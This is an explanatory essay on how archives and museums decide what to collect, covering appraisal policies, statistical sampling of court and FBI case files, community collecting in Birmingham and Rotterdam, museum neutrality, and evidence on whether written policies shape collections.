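The Hoover Institution Library and Archives' mission is to collect important material on political, social and economic change in the world, and almost any modern document could fit that description. Its *Hoover Library and Archives Collection Development Policy* (2019) narrows the mission to a list of subjects, such as the world wars, refugee movements, propaganda and émigré communities. The policy also excludes collections that matter only to the history of one state or town.

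Suppose the family of an exiled Hungarian journalist offers Hoover 40 boxes of papers. Émigré communities are on the list, so the offer is in scope. A curator then appraises the papers, asking whether they are rare, significant and of permanent value, whether the journalist saw events from an unusual position, and how much similar material exists. If another archive already held most of the journalist's papers, Hoover would not normally seek the rest, because its staff believe one person's papers belong together.

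If the curator accepts the papers, a processor opens the folders, indexes them and updates the finding aid. She might remove ten boxes of printed newspapers that several libraries hold, because the policy rarely admits published matter. She might also take out some letters about a sister's illness, since processors may discard papers to protect privacy.

Staff may appraise all or part of the collection again years later. If they find material that is out of scope, insignificant or duplicated, they can deaccession it by sending it to a more suitable archive, returning it to the donor or throwing it away. They may also discard gifts that arrive without prior agreement, and they don't have to acknowledge them.

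The staff therefore decide individual cases under rules the committees control. The word "significant" leaves them plenty of room, so another curator might have judged the journalist too minor to keep. Jo and Gebru add that archivists record their appraisal decisions, so later researchers can at least find out who decided and why.

### What the British National Archives will take

Hoover can decline any offer, but the National Archives at Kew, successor to the office where Jenkinson worked, operates under the Public Records Act. Its *Records collection policy* gives three purposes for collecting: to help hold the government to account, to serve as the government's long-term memory, and to support research.

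Each government body has an official who selects its records, and the head of the National Archives, as Keeper of Public Records, supervises. This is a compromise between Jenkinson, who left the choice to officials, and Schellenberg, who gave it to archivists. Together they look for records of four kinds:

- the main policies and actions of government, including the research behind a policy and later reviews of whether it worked;
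- the structure of government and how it reaches decisions, such as the minutes of Cabinet committees;
- the state's dealings with citizens, including case files with extensive information about people's lives, and government websites;
- the state's dealings with the physical environment, such as the effects of its policies on nature.

The National Archives refuses routine case files, temporary papers and records of internal administration. It also refuses duplicates, such as copies of papers that Parliament has already published.

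Some limits have nothing to do with a record's historical value. Paper takes up expensive storage, so the staff consider very large collections case by case and may ask for digital copies instead. They may also turn away unusual digital formats and paper that is badly burnt, torn or water-damaged. A department that kept its files in a damp basement could therefore have fewer records in the archive than one that kept them in a dry attic, so a historian should not assume that missing records were unimportant.

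If a Cabinet committee spent a year arguing about whether to close half the country's rural hospitals, for example, its minutes would document a major decision. The departmental official should therefore select them, even if the public could not see them for decades. A second copy in another ministry would not need to be selected, because it would be a duplicate.

Suppose a folder contains an office manager's orders for chairs and a dispute about a broken lift. These records concern internal administration, so the department should destroy them once it no longer needs them.

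A hard case would be 60,000 compensation claims from farmers whose cattle the state slaughtered during an epidemic. If each claim is a one-page form with a sum of money, the claims are routine case files and should be destroyed. But if the files also contain maps, vets' reports and letters from the families, they might "contribute substantially" to knowledge of the country's people and communities, which is the policy's test for keeping case files. At a centimetre each, they would also fill 600 metres of shelf. The staff at Kew would have to weigh the files' value against their bulk, and might accept digital copies or let county archives keep the local claims. Even with the policy's criteria, two sensible archivists could disagree about whether the files are routine.

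The rules are looser for private papers offered as gifts. The Keeper may accept them if they meet any one of seven criteria, one of which is that the gift advances the National Archives' strategic aims.

For government datasets in particular, the staff try to collect validated data in as raw a form as possible, along with information about why and how officials created it. A table of unemployment figures is of little use to a reader who doesn't know whom the officials counted as unemployed.

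### Finding the gaps

The National Archives' *Writing a Collections Development Policy and Plan* (2018) is a guide for other British archives. It separates the policy, which gives the reasons for collecting, from the plan, which sets out the work for the next few years.

Before choosing priorities, archivists should compare their holdings with what they are supposed to collect. Suppose a county archive covers the whole life of its county. Its index has 4,000 entries for farming and a dozen for the textile mills, although the mills once employed a third of the county's workers. The archivists could then make the mills a priority, find out whether any records survive, and approach the families and firms that might own them.

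Counting index entries is quick, but it can mislead in the same way as Ham's search for Milwaukee's beer. The comparison also identifies gaps only against the archive's existing remit, so if the remit leaves someone out, the absence of that person's papers won't show up as a gap.

Senior managers should then approve the policy, so that staff have support for decisions that may upset people, such as ending collecting on a subject. A panel that meets regularly to consider offers also spares front-desk staff from having to answer donors on the spot. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary quotes the archivist Bruce Dearstyne as saying that a good policy lets an agency "gracefully decline unwanted items".

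The guidance recommends publishing the policy, so that donors and neighbouring archives know what the institution wants, and setting a review date, typically three to five years ahead. But an archive that announces which manuscripts it hopes to buy may push up their price, so its staff can reasonably keep those plans confidential.

An older checklist, The National Archives' *Archive Collection Policy Statements* (2004), quotes the policies of British archives. One archive promised to keep selected records permanently. Another reserved the right to review its records in light of how much researchers used them and to recommend destroying some, which is not fully in line with the national standard, according to the checklist. A third promised to reflect every aspect of its area's past and present "as objectively as possible". Its staff evidently wanted something like a fair picture of the area,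 despite what Huang and Liem say about archives in general.

### How deeply to collect

The Library of Congress grades subjects from 0 to 5 by how thoroughly it collects them, because it covers almost everything and simply including or excluding subjects would be too crude. At level 0 it does not collect, and at level 1 it takes only a few basic works. A level 2 collection introduces the subject, and a level 3 collection can support most university teaching. Level 4 covers the major sources that an independent researcher needs. At level 5 the Library tries to acquire every significant work in a defined field, in all relevant languages.

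A librarian collecting books on beekeeping at level 2 might buy an encyclopedia and some good recent introductions. At level 4 she would add specialist journals, conference papers and foreign monographs. A reader who finds few books on a subject can look up its level and learn whether the Library meant to have more. The levels don't show whether the Library chose the right one for each subject.

An archive may have to change its collection policy when collecting everything becomes impractical. In 2010, the Library of Congress agreed to keep every public tweet. In December 2017, according to a passage in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary, it announced that it could no longer manage the volume and would accept only a selection. From 2018, it planned to choose tweets by theme and event, such as an election.

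The two policies suit different research. With every public tweet, a linguist could measure how quickly a new word spread among Twitter's users. A collection of election tweets wouldn't work for that, because people who post about elections may not write like everyone else. The Library could instead have kept a random 1% of public tweets, which would still have allowed that measurement but lost almost all the conversations. If each tweet had a 1 in 100 chance of being kept, a tweet and its reply would both be kept only 1 time in 10,000.

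### Random samples of court files

Archivists do use random samples where they have an enormous number of similar files. *Sampling in Archives* (1984) distinguishes picking out the most significant files from drawing a statistical sample that reflects the whole series, both of which archivists call sampling. *Archival Sampling* (Bradsher and Ambacher, 1992) adds that archivists can use a statistical sample to help decide what a series is worth, or can keep only the sample.

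In 1978 a team led by Michael Hindus began by considering the worth of the Massachusetts Superior Court's case files. The court had 2.7 million files from 1859 to 1959, which filled 35,000 cubic feet, according to the Society of American Archivists' *statistical sampling* entry. The team took equal numbers of cases from ten evenly spaced years in two counties, urban Suffolk and rural Hampshire, using a computer to pick docket numbers at random. Hindus, Hammett and Hobson (1980) counted 1,968 civil and 1,422 criminal cases in *Massachusetts Superior Court Files, 1859-1959*, but the data released by Hindus, Hammett and Hobson (2010) include 1,952 criminal cases.

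They rated each file for historical interest. A file could score because the crime was unusual, a party to the case was famous, or the papers were exceptional, such as the testimony of a woman who moved to the city and unwittingly ended up in a brothel. They found that a file's size was an important predictor of its interest. In *Sampling Methodology and its Application*, Kolish also concludes from their work that only a small minority of files add much to what the court's registers already record.

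Massachusetts courts still keep samples. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Order regarding sampling of case records* (2022) tells Superior Court clerks in seven of the state's 14 counties to keep at least these shares of the files that no other rule protects:

| Years | Share | Docket numbers ending in |
|---|---|---|
| 1860–1889 | 20% | 0 and 5 |
| 1890–1919 | 10% | 0 |
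| 1920–1969 | 5% | 00, 20, 40, 60 and 80 |
| from 1970 | 2% | 00 and 50 |

Four other counties must keep every case from before 2000, and the remaining three must keep 10% of cases from 1860 to 1968 and 2% of later cases. The Massachusetts Court System's *Record retention introduction* also encourages clerks to save papers of local significance.

Clerks generally number cases as they arrive, so whether a number ends in 50 has nothing to do with who is suing whom. But anyone who uses the files has to remember that the share kept differs by period. Suppose a historian finds 200 assault cases from the 1880s and 200 from the 1970s. Each early file stands for five cases and each late one for 50, so the court heard roughly 1,000 assault cases in the first decade and 10,000 in the second. Clerks must therefore stamp each file "Sampled" and note on the boxes where to find the selection criteria.

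Kolish, who worked on a similar project in Quebec, gives the best argument for keeping a random sample. Courts spend most of their time on routine cases, so archivists who kept only the best files would preserve "the caviar and champagne at the expense of the bread-and-butter". Jenkinson had a similar worry about the pension files. Because it sampled, the Quebec committee also didn't have to judge some courts less important than others.

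The drawback is that most of the remarkable files disappear along with the dull ones. The committee reduced this loss by keeping all the main registers and all files from before 1920, a period for which historians have fewer other sources. It also kept every case that went to appeal, partly because appeal files contain transcripts of testimony. Identifying those cases took more than a year of work in over 70 places.

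Filing systems also made sampling difficult. From 1926 to the mid-1940s, Montreal's Superior Court assigned new cases to six registers in turn, so consecutive cases had numbers a thousand apart. The staff needed a formula to work out which files they would have selected under a simple numbering system. Clerks had filed one series of debt cases by surname. Nobody could reconstruct the order of the cases at a reasonable cost, so the archivists had to consider keeping the whole series or taking a rougher sample.

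### The FBI's 25 million files

The largest test of these methods came from a lawsuit filed in June 1979 to stop the destruction of the FBI's case files. Steinwall's *FBI Files Case* describes the plaintiffs as social action organisations, historians, journalists and others. In January 1980 Judge Harold Greene ordered the US National Archives and the FBI to produce a plan for the files. Bradsher's *The FBI Records Appraisal* (1988) calls the resulting appraisal the most extensive and expensive that federal archivists had carried out.

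The FBI had about 25 million case files in 214 classes, one for each kind of investigation, such as kidnapping or sabotage. Seventeen archivists could not read them all. The National Archives and Records Service's *Appraisal of the Records of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (1981) explains that the archivists first planned to read about one headquarters file in 2,000. That would have given them only one file from a class of 1,500, so they took at least 35 files from every class of that size or larger, and between 5 and 20 from smaller ones. This doubled the headquarters sample. They also drew files from seven field offices and two offices abroad.

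Within each class they used interval sampling with a random start. Bradsher and Ambacher give the example of an archivist who wants about 165 of 350,000 traffic files. She picks a random starting number, say 1,652, and then takes every 2,122nd file after it: 3,774, 5,896 and so on. The chosen files are spread evenly over time, and her own interests don't affect which ones she picks.

Many people did not trust the government to do this honestly, so the archivists took precautions. FBI staff did not see the list of files until the morning of each inspection. Archivists went with them to fetch the files and locked the files in their own cabinets overnight. They replaced a missing odd-numbered file with the next one up, and a missing even-numbered file with the next one down. The FBI did cover informants' names, tax information and grand jury testimony before the archivists read anything.

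The team rated the research potential of each file as high, medium, low or none. In the main sample, 0.9% of files rated high, 4.8% medium and 73% none. Two-thirds of the files were less than a quarter of an inch thick. As in Massachusetts, thickness was the best single predictor of research potential. Among 276 bulky headquarters files that the team read separately, only 28% had no research value.

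The archivists then used the ratings to decide what to keep. In some classes they kept all or nearly all the headquarters files. In classes of little interest, they kept only a small "evidential" sample to document how the FBI worked. For example, they kept 5% of a class with between 401 and 10,000 files, and 500 files from any larger class. In classes of more interest, they kept an "informational" sample of 1,500 to 5,000 files, large enough for statistical research.

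Small appraisal samples are good for showing that most files in a class have little value, but bad for finding rare valuable ones. If one file in ten had value, a random sample of 35 would miss all the valuable files only 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ = 0.025). If one in a hundred had value, it would miss them all 70% of the time (0.99³⁵ = 0.70). In a class of 50,000 files, archivists could then mark most of the 500 valuable files for destruction without having seen one.

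The team therefore kept the bulky headquarters files as well, and drew up a list of exceptional cases to save whether or not they were in the sample. It asked some 500 history departments, scholars, journalists and others for suggestions, and received about 200 replies. The National Archives and Records Service puts the list at about 3,000 cases in one passage and 4,000 in another. Twelve criteria were meant to identify exceptional cases that nobody had listed, as well as future ones.

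Bradsher and Ambacher insist that archivists draw the random sample first and keep the exceptional files apart from it. Suppose a series has 10,000 files, of which 100 are exceptional. A 5% sample has 500 files, about five of them exceptional. If an archivist saves the other 95 and mixes them in, exceptional files make up 100 of 595, or 17%, instead of 1%. If she removes the exceptional files before sampling, the sample has none. If she keeps the two sets separate and labels them, they can serve both statisticians and biographers.

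Choosing bulky files also biases the collection toward people the FBI spent a long time investigating. The resulting collection is good evidence of who interested the FBI, but a poor guide to who was dangerous or important.

The plan saved about 50,000 cubic feet of records, which the team estimated at 20% of the FBI's total. Federal agencies usually keep a far smaller share. According to the US National Archives, now called NARA, Judge Greene accepted the schedule in September 1986.

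In 1975 and 1976 the National Archives had itself approved FBI requests to destroy many field office files, and the FBI destroyed a large number of them before the lawsuit. When the team tried to compare 968 headquarters files with their field office counterparts, it could find fewer than 200 of those counterparts.

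## How do museums decide what to collect?

Archivists usually choose among papers that an office or a family has already accumulated. Museum curators could collect almost anything, and nobody has a list of all the world's objects from which to draw a random sample. Curators choose objects according to a stated purpose and a written policy, both of which their profession requires.

### The ICOM code of ethics

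The International Council of Museums (ICOM) launched its first code of ethics in Buenos Aires in 1986, according to the Museums Association's *Icom adopts revised code of ethics for museums* (2026). The current version dates from June 25, 2026. ICOM's general assembly in Paris approved it with 85.9% of the vote, according to *ICOM Code of Ethics* (2026), a notice from CIMAM, an association of modern art museums. Following the code is a condition of ICOM membership, and other museums can use it as a guide.

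ICOM (2026) expects every museum to adopt a mission statement that guides all its activities, and to "develop, publish and adhere to" a collections policy. The museum's governing body should approve the policy and review it regularly. Before accepting an object, staff should research its origin and complete history, and make sure they can look after it in the long term. They should refuse objects from occupied territories, and fossils that may have been dug up without permission.

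ICOM's rules mainly cover how a museum acquires objects, not which objects it should collect. ICOM asks museums to represent diverse cultures, but it sets no proportions and requires no particular subjects, so a museum devoted to lawnmowers could comply as fully as a national gallery. The code therefore supports Huang and Liem's description of museums as institutions that choose by their own missions, and it leaves each museum to justify its mission.

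### What British museums have to write down

British museums that want official accreditation must have a collections development policy. Arts Council England, which runs the scheme with partner bodies in the rest of the United Kingdom, has just revised the accreditation standard. The Museums Association's *ACE publishes new iteration of Museum Accreditation Standard* (2026) reports that the new version refers to repatriation, and that museums will have less paperwork to do. Under the previous standard, the Welsh Government's *Museum Accreditation Scheme guidance* (2025) asked for a policy with these parts:

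- the museum's statement of purpose, the history of its collections and an overview of what it holds now;
- themes and priorities for future collecting;
- themes and priorities for "rationalisation and disposal", which means reviewing the collection and removing what doesn't belong;
- the legal and ethical rules for acquiring and disposing of objects;
- the collecting policies of other museums in the same field;
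- a date for review, at most five years ahead.

Most museums start from Arts Council England's *Collections development policy template* (2014), which has standard clauses on matters such as legal ownership, illicit trade, human remains and art looted in the Nazi era. For collecting themes, the template has only a blank and an instruction to insert the museum's priorities. Assessors check that the themes fit the museum's purpose. The Welsh Government also tells museums to describe their collections' weaknesses, but its checklist doesn't cover whether the themes are fair to local people.

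Suppose a museum in a fishing port exists to tell the story of the town and its boats. Its governors choose three themes for its collecting policy: fish processing since 1950, the women who gutted and packed the catch, and the foreign crews who work on the boats today. A resident offers 300 Victorian dolls. The dolls fit none of the themes, and the museum has promised to go outside its policy only in exceptional circumstances. In the policy's section on other museums, the curator finds one 20 miles away that collects toys, and sends the resident there. When the same resident offers her mother's gutting knife and apron, the curator checks that she owns them and that the store has room, and accepts them.

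The museum also has a stuffed tiger that a sea captain donated in the 1920s. The curator can't get rid of it on her own. Under the template, the governing body decides after taking expert advice and consulting people such as donors, researchers and local communities. The museum must first offer the tiger to other accredited museums, as a gift or for sale. If none wants it, the museum advertises it and waits at least two months before considering other takers. Destruction is a last resort, and any money from a sale must benefit the collection.

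Museums can choose a clause that rules out selling objects mainly to raise money. The alternative clause allows such sales if the museum meets five conditions, including that the object lies outside its core collection and that the museum has already explored other sources of funds.

These precautions make a museum's mistakes in deaccessioning easier to correct than an archivist's, because a tiger that has moved to another museum still exists and a shredded file doesn't. But a museum doesn't have to consult anyone about what it leaves uncollected. If the port's governors had never thought of the foreign crews, the museum would have broken no rule, and in fifty years there might be little of theirs left to collect.

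### A house that collects by acquaintance

Jane Austen's House, the Hampshire cottage where the novelist spent her last years, has an unusually strict collecting rule based on its purpose. It decided to collect only items connected with people Austen knew, and to find new homes for the rest, according to the National Lottery Heritage Fund's *Making real changes in collections development*.

The rule settles most offers quickly. It excludes a costume from a film of *Pride and Prejudice* and a butter churn from an unknown cottage of 1810, although visitors might learn more about village life from the churn than from a receipt signed by one of Austen's brothers, which the rule allows. The resulting collection will heavily over-represent the clergy, gentry and naval officers of Georgian England, but that hardly matters because visitors come to learn about Austen.

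The rule does have a less obvious skew. It treats the servants Austen knew the same as the baronets, but few servants' possessions survive with their owner's name attached, so a curator who applies it perfectly will still collect far more from the baronets.

### Collecting Birmingham

Birmingham's museums have about a million objects in nine venues, according to The Best in Heritage's *Birmingham Museums Trust*. When Ellen McAdam arrived from Glasgow to run them in 2013, she noticed that the displays showed little of the city since the Second World War, especially the lives of immigrants and working-class residents. The collection did have plenty of Pre-Raphaelite art, she remarks in Charity Awards' *Sharing power, building trust*. Glaswegians who found their grandfather's medals in an attic would think of giving them to the museum, but in Birmingham only the very wealthy had a tradition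 of donating.

McAdam's explanation attributes the bias to who offered things. Even a museum that accepts good gifts impartially will reflect the people who give. So in 2015 Birmingham Museums Trust began Collecting Birmingham, a three-year project to look for material itself. In *One year in*, the trust appealed to anyone who had lived in four inner-city wards (Ladywood, Aston, Soho and Nechells) for stories, donations and suggestions of things to buy.

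In the first year, as Huang and Liem describe it, the trust mainly held focus groups about life in the city and recruited local ambassadors to publicise the project. Staff then realised that most participants were already involved in heritage in some way. In the second year they took the project to neighbourhood venues and events, and met a wider range of people. More contentious objects relating to race and religion came up.

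The vaccine surveys had the same problem. People who accept an invitation to talk about heritage differ from their neighbours in ways that affect what they think is worth keeping, so more focus groups of the same kind would have produced similar suggestions. The change in the objects is good evidence that the recruitment method had been shaping the collection.

By the end of the project, the trust had acquired 1,800 objects and consulted 3,541 people at 83 events, and Charity Awards' *Birmingham Museums Trust* credits the project with attracting more diverse visitors. The awards profile is unlikely to dwell on failures, and it doesn't cover what the staff would have bought on their own. The people consulted were also a tiny, self-selected part of a city of more than a million. But the trust wanted to find subjects its collection lacked, not to estimate average opinion in Birmingham, and for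 that purpose a few hundred people from the right neighbourhoods can be more useful than a representative sample of the city.

In the summer of 2024 Birmingham Museums Trust sent 5,000 letters to households to recruit a citizens' jury on what the city needs and wants from its museums. It received 87 replies, a response rate below 2%, and chose 28 of those people at random to form a jury that reflected the population. This selection could correct for characteristics that the organisers recorded, such as age, but not for the likelihood that people who answer a letter about museums like museums more than most.

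### A minivan that stays on the road

Museum Rotterdam went further and gave up much of the choice of what to collect. Its project Authentic Rotterdam Heritage (*Echt Rotterdams Erfgoed*) started with a Volkswagen minivan in which a Bulgarian named Kamen drove his compatriots between Bulgaria and the Netherlands. Huang and Liem recount that the museum's staff saw the van as an embodiment of a changing city and a changing Europe. Kamen still needed it, so they registered it as object number 0001 and left it with him.

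After identifying about 30 items, the museum asked residents for proposals and received more than it could handle. It then invited residents to form a committee, which since 2017 has set the criteria and met regularly to decide what to include. By 2022 the collection had a hundred entries, including a church that gives food and shelter to people in need, the city's Summer Carnival, and Ahmed Aboutaleb, then the mayor.

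Few of these things would qualify under an ordinary collections policy. The museum can't guarantee the long-term conservation that ICOM asks for when the owner may sell the van for scrap at any time. It can preserve photographs, interviews, and the committee's reasons for choosing the van. A historian in 2100 may therefore learn a lot about why Rotterdammers thought the van mattered but be unable to look inside it. But the museum wanted to record a transport service between two countries, and a van in storage would no longer provide one.

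Huang and Liem think that residents, both here and in Birmingham, drew attention to aspects of city life that museum staff would probably have missed, and that seems likely. But a residents' committee has its own interests, and its members volunteered, like Birmingham's first focus groups, so letting them choose replaces the curators' bias with the volunteers'. The benefit is that the committee's members know different things from the curators, and the written criteria let other residents argue with the committee.

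For a project called Fashioning Africa, Brighton's museums set up a diverse panel of specialist advisers. The National Lottery Heritage Fund reports that the museums have committed to the same approach in all future collecting projects.

### Sweden's attempt to cover a whole society

A museum can leave out most of society without doing harm if other museums collect what it omits, but somebody has to check that they do. Swedish museums of cultural history formed a network for this purpose in 1977. It was called SAMDOK, from the Swedish for "documentation of the present", and its secretariat was at the Nordiska museet, a large museum of Swedish life in Stockholm.

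The members divided contemporary society among working groups called pools. Most early pools covered a branch of the economy, and another covered life at home. A museum in a steel town could study steelworkers while another studied office staff or farmers, so neither had to cover the whole country. Fieldworkers interviewed people at work and at home and photographed their surroundings. They sometimes brought back only a few objects or none. This was practical because an industrial country makes far more things in a year than its museums could ever store.

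Each member of SAMDOK chose deliberately what to collect, but the network as a whole aimed at coverage. It came closer than any single museum to what Ham and Booms had wanted from archives, and it is evidence against a simple reading of Huang and Liem's remark that museums don't seek unbiased samples.

It aimed to include something from every part of society, rather than to represent each part in proportion to its size. Suppose one museum spends a year with three families and another spends a year with the staff of one sawmill. Their interviews would record two parts of Swedish life in great detail, but nobody could use them to estimate how many Swedes are unhappy at work.

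Coverage also depends on how the list divides society. A list organised by branch of the economy will include sawmills but has no obvious place for a minority whose members work in every branch. SAMDOK later regrouped its pools, adding one for the life of the Sami, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, and one for encounters between cultures. Like the photographer who sorted labourers by race, the museums had to decide which differences between people mattered.

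### The painting now called "Isabella"

Museums keep selecting after an object arrives, because someone has to describe it, and the description determines who finds it and what they think it is. The Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam has a portrait of a seated girl with a fan, painted by Simon Maris around 1906. When the museum acquired it in 1922, its catalogue described the girl as an "East Indian type" and an "Oriental girl". In the 1970s a curator titled it "Little Negress".

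That title set off a public debate in 2015, and the museum formed a team from several departments to examine its language. The team first renamed the picture "Young Woman with a Fan". In 2020, research in the Maris family's archives showed that the sitter's first name was Isabella and that she was 12 years old.

The second correction was needed because "Young Woman with a Fan", though inoffensive, was wrong. The sitter was a girl of 12. Staff needed provenance research, not just more careful wording, to find the right title. The older titles were also inaccurate, and they disagreed about which part of the world she came from. They were biased on two of Waters and Honenberger's grounds, since they misinformed readers and presented the sitter as a specimen at a time when a European sitter could expect to be named.

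The case led the museum to revise other terms. Its texts now refer to "enslaved" people instead of "slaves", and avoid "exotic" for anyone who differs from a European norm. The Dutch National Museum of World Cultures published a list of such terms, *Words Matter*, which it calls a work in progress. The list includes the discredited terms and explains what is wrong with them.

Huang and Liem point out that museums can change their language in this way without erasing the earlier wording. A cataloguer can put "Isabella" on the wall label and keep each earlier title in the object's record, with its date and, if possible, the name of the person who chose it. Researchers need the old titles to trace the painting through old inventories and exhibition catalogues. The titles are also evidence about the museum, much as Jenkinson's prejudiced pension file is evidence about the pension office. But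 a visitor who searches the online catalogue may still come across an insult, so the museum has to decide where to show the old titles and how to explain them.

### Should a museum be neutral?

Many people in the profession now say that museums cannot be neutral and should stop claiming to be. In 2017 two American museum educators, La Tanya Autry and Mike Murawski, launched a campaign under the slogan "Museums Are Not Neutral". Huang and Liem also argue that a museum which decides what counts as significant heritage always presents one perspective among several. They say curators should practise "cultural humility", which means acknowledging how their own backgrounds influence their work and finding ways to deal with that. On this view, a museum should say what it favours, as the Baltimore Museum of Art did when it announced that it would buy only works by women in 2020.

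Others think museums earn the public's trust by being impartial. In 2013 the research firm BritainThinks held discussions with members of the public for the Museums Association. Participants valued museums, unlike politicians and the press, as a source of unbiased information, and many resisted the idea that museums should promote social justice. In September 2020 Oliver Dowden, then the British culture secretary, reminded publicly funded museums that they had to act impartially.

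Members of the International Council of Museums (ICOM) have argued for years about the purpose of museums. In 2019 its leaders proposed to define museums as "democratising, inclusive and polyphonic spaces" that contribute to social justice and global equality. Critics objected that the drafting was opaque and that ICOM had consulted too few members, and the assembly postponed the vote. The definition that members adopted in 2022 calls museums inclusive but leaves out social justice. Under ICOM's 2026 code, museums are to practise social justice and "tackle systemic racism", and they must also give accurate information and resist political influence.

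A museum can be accurate and independent without being neutral. A museum of slavery can condemn slavery and still get every date right. Subjects on which visitors disagree are harder. Suppose a museum in a former coalfield collects material on the British miners' strike of 1984–85. The choice of subject isn't neutral, since the museum could have spent the money on Roman coins instead. But the curators can still collect from strikers, from miners who went on working and from the police, and can write labels that each group would recognise as fair. Even if all selection expresses a point of view, it doesn't follow that this kind of even-handedness is impossible, or that visitors are wrong to want it.

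Defenders of impartiality tend to make the mistake of judging a museum by what it announces. Dowden's letter also told museums that the government did not support removing contested statues, so he was asking them both to be impartial and to take the government's side. Birmingham's galleries could have passed as impartial in 2013 because nobody had announced a preference for the wealthy, but the works on the walls showed one.

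Both sides make the claim about trust, which is a factual one. In ICOM UK's *Arts Council England to use ICOM’s Definition of a Museum* (2026), Maria Blyzinsky, co-chair of ICOM's British committee, welcomes ICOM's inclusive definition because it affirms museums as "spaces of public trust". The 2013 discussions are evidence of what people said they wanted from museums, but they can't show whether people trust a museum less once it has openly stated its priorities. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the same visitors before and after a museum did so.

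## Do written policies make collections fairer and more independent?

Museums and archives defend deliberate selection partly by citing their written policies. Researchers can test that defence by asking what staff do when somebody offers them material outside the policy, or by looking at what the collections contain.

### How many archives keep to their policies?

In the spring of 2000, Cynthia Sauer sent a questionnaire to 100 American repositories that collect other people's papers. Of the 78 she counted, 51 (65%) had a written collection policy, and another 25 said they had an unwritten one (Sauer 2001, *Doing the Best We Can*). A slightly earlier survey of more than 3,500 repositories in 21 states found written policies in fewer than 40%. Sauer thinks her figure was higher partly because she wrote to professional archivists who knew the literature.

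The Society of American Archivists' *Collection development policy survey* (2017) found that 80% of institutions (267 of 332) had a policy. Its organisers recruited through mailing lists, so archivists with a policy may have been more likely to answer, and the rise since 2000 may be smaller than it looks. Only 37% of those who answered a further question had put their policy online, and only 27% had a committee or board that governed collecting. One archivist without a policy wrote, "Uh, I know what I'm doing?" Another explained that the institution's lawyers advised against writing rules that limited its own actions.

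Repositories didn't always follow their collecting policies. In Sauer's survey, 20 of 50 repositories with a written policy (40%) had at some point ignored it to take a particular collection, compared with 12 of 25 (48%) with an unwritten one. These figures count repositories that had done so at least once, so they don't show how often it happened. The most common reason, given by 23 of 33 repositories, was fear of offending a donor. Sixteen had worried that the papers would be destroyed if they refused them.

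Of the 43 archivists who told Sauer how their policies came to be written, 31 said their first policy had been drafted to cover the existing holdings. Only nine of the 51 written policies identified weaknesses in the holdings. An archive that began with mill owners' papers could therefore write a policy that didn't count the lack of mill workers' papers as a gap.

### Saying no to a donor or a dean

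Written policies might still help staff resist pressure. Of the 51 repositories with written policies, 28 had come under pressure to accept a collection outside their scope, and 13 of those had refused one. Of the 25 with unwritten policies, eight had come under similar pressure, and two of those had refused. Sauer concludes that a written policy makes a repository somewhat more "pressure-proof".

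The gap between 46% and 25% is in the direction she expected, but the sample is tiny. If the form of the policy made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about one time in four. The repositories with written policies also tended to collect more actively, so something other than the document may explain the difference.

Policies seem to have helped archivists more in defending acquisitions than in refusing them. Nearly half of the repositories with written policies (24 of 51) had cited them to justify a controversial acquisition. Of the 24 repositories with unwritten policies, four had done so and ten didn't know whether they had.

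One such acquisition was a set of Ku Klux Klan papers that the Clarke Historical Library in Michigan bought. Frank Boles described the case in 1994. The papers clearly fell within the library's draft policy, so when critics accused the staff of institutional racism, the staff could answer that they were following a reasoned plan. The policy also helped settle which library should have the papers. Another Michigan library wanted them, but its director withdrew after the two institutions met and compared their policies and holdings. Sauer adds that the Clarke's staff might have had less trouble if they had argued from the policy earlier and more forcefully.

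Administrators of the parent organisation, typically a university, had put pressure on 19 of the 36 repositories, and donors had put pressure on 18. The Society of American Archivists quotes a 1988 passage by Phillips, who thought that few university administrators would try to learn about their manuscript department's collecting policies. Phillips added that the department could resist "political commitments" better if those policies were written and officially endorsed. A written policy could plausibly help when, for example, a dean has promised a friend that the library will take the friend's papers. But the people who endorse a policy can usually amend it, and six of the 51 repositories had changed theirs to accommodate a particular collection.

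### Whose work is in American art museums?

Topaz, Klingenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity of artists in major U.S. museums*, estimated the demographics of artists in the collections of 18 large museums. They drew a random sample of about 11,500 artist records from the museums' online catalogues and paid online workers to look up each artist's sex, ethnicity, national origin and year of birth. At least five workers researched each record, and the researchers accepted an answer only when the workers largely agreed. They threw out 12% of the work because eight workers had submitted large amounts of false information. They checked 374 records by hand and found no errors about sex and one about ethnicity.

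Of the artists the workers could classify, 12.6% were women. 85.4% were white, 9.0% Asian, 2.8% Hispanic and 1.2% Black. White men made up 75.7%.

The estimated share of women is probably too low. One museum, the Nelson-Atkins in Kansas City, gives the sex of some of its artists. The workers had reached a confident answer about the sex of 96% of those men but only 69% of those women, presumably because less has been written online about women. If they missed women at that rate everywhere, the true share would be nearer 17%. Topaz and colleagues also left out the 12% of records that didn't name an individual, including entries such as "North American Indian". Museums often don't know who wove a blanket or painted a pot, so the figures describe the named artists in a collection better than everything in it.

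The museums differ a good deal from one another, as some of the figures that Topaz and colleagues give show:

| Museum | Women | Black artists | Average year of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Museum of Art, New York | 7.3% | 0.2% | 1804 |
| High Museum of Art, Atlanta | 10.7% | 10.6% | 1866 |
| Museum of Modern Art, New York | 11.0% | 2.0% | 1921 |
| Whitney Museum of American Art, New York | 22.1% | 2.3% | 1932 |
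| Museum of Contemporary Art, Los Angeles | 24.9% | 2.7% | 1949 |

A museum of older art will have fewer women artists because few women could train and sell as artists before the twentieth century. But Topaz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a museum's mission and the diversity of its artists, and they conclude that a museum could become more diverse without changing the periods and regions it covers. For women, the relationship looks stronger. Women were 7 to 10% of artists at the five museums whose artists had the earliest average birth years, and 11 to 25% at the four with the latest. Still, the Whitney had twice the Museum of Modern Art's share of women, although their artists' average birth years were only 11 years apart. The periods and regions covered by the High Museum in Atlanta also don't obviously explain why it has so many more Black artists than the other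 museums.

Museums like these have policies. The American Alliance of Museums, for example, requires accredited museums to have a mission statement and a collections management policy. A typical policy names periods, places and kinds of object. A curator told to collect "American painting since 1900" could follow that instruction whether women painted 5% or 50% of the pictures bought.

None of this shows that policies have no effect, because Topaz and colleagues had no museums without policies for comparison. They also inferred each museum's mission from the art it owned instead of reading its written statement. Their figures do show that an institution can choose deliberately, under a written mission, and still end up with a collection that leaves out most of the people it might have included.

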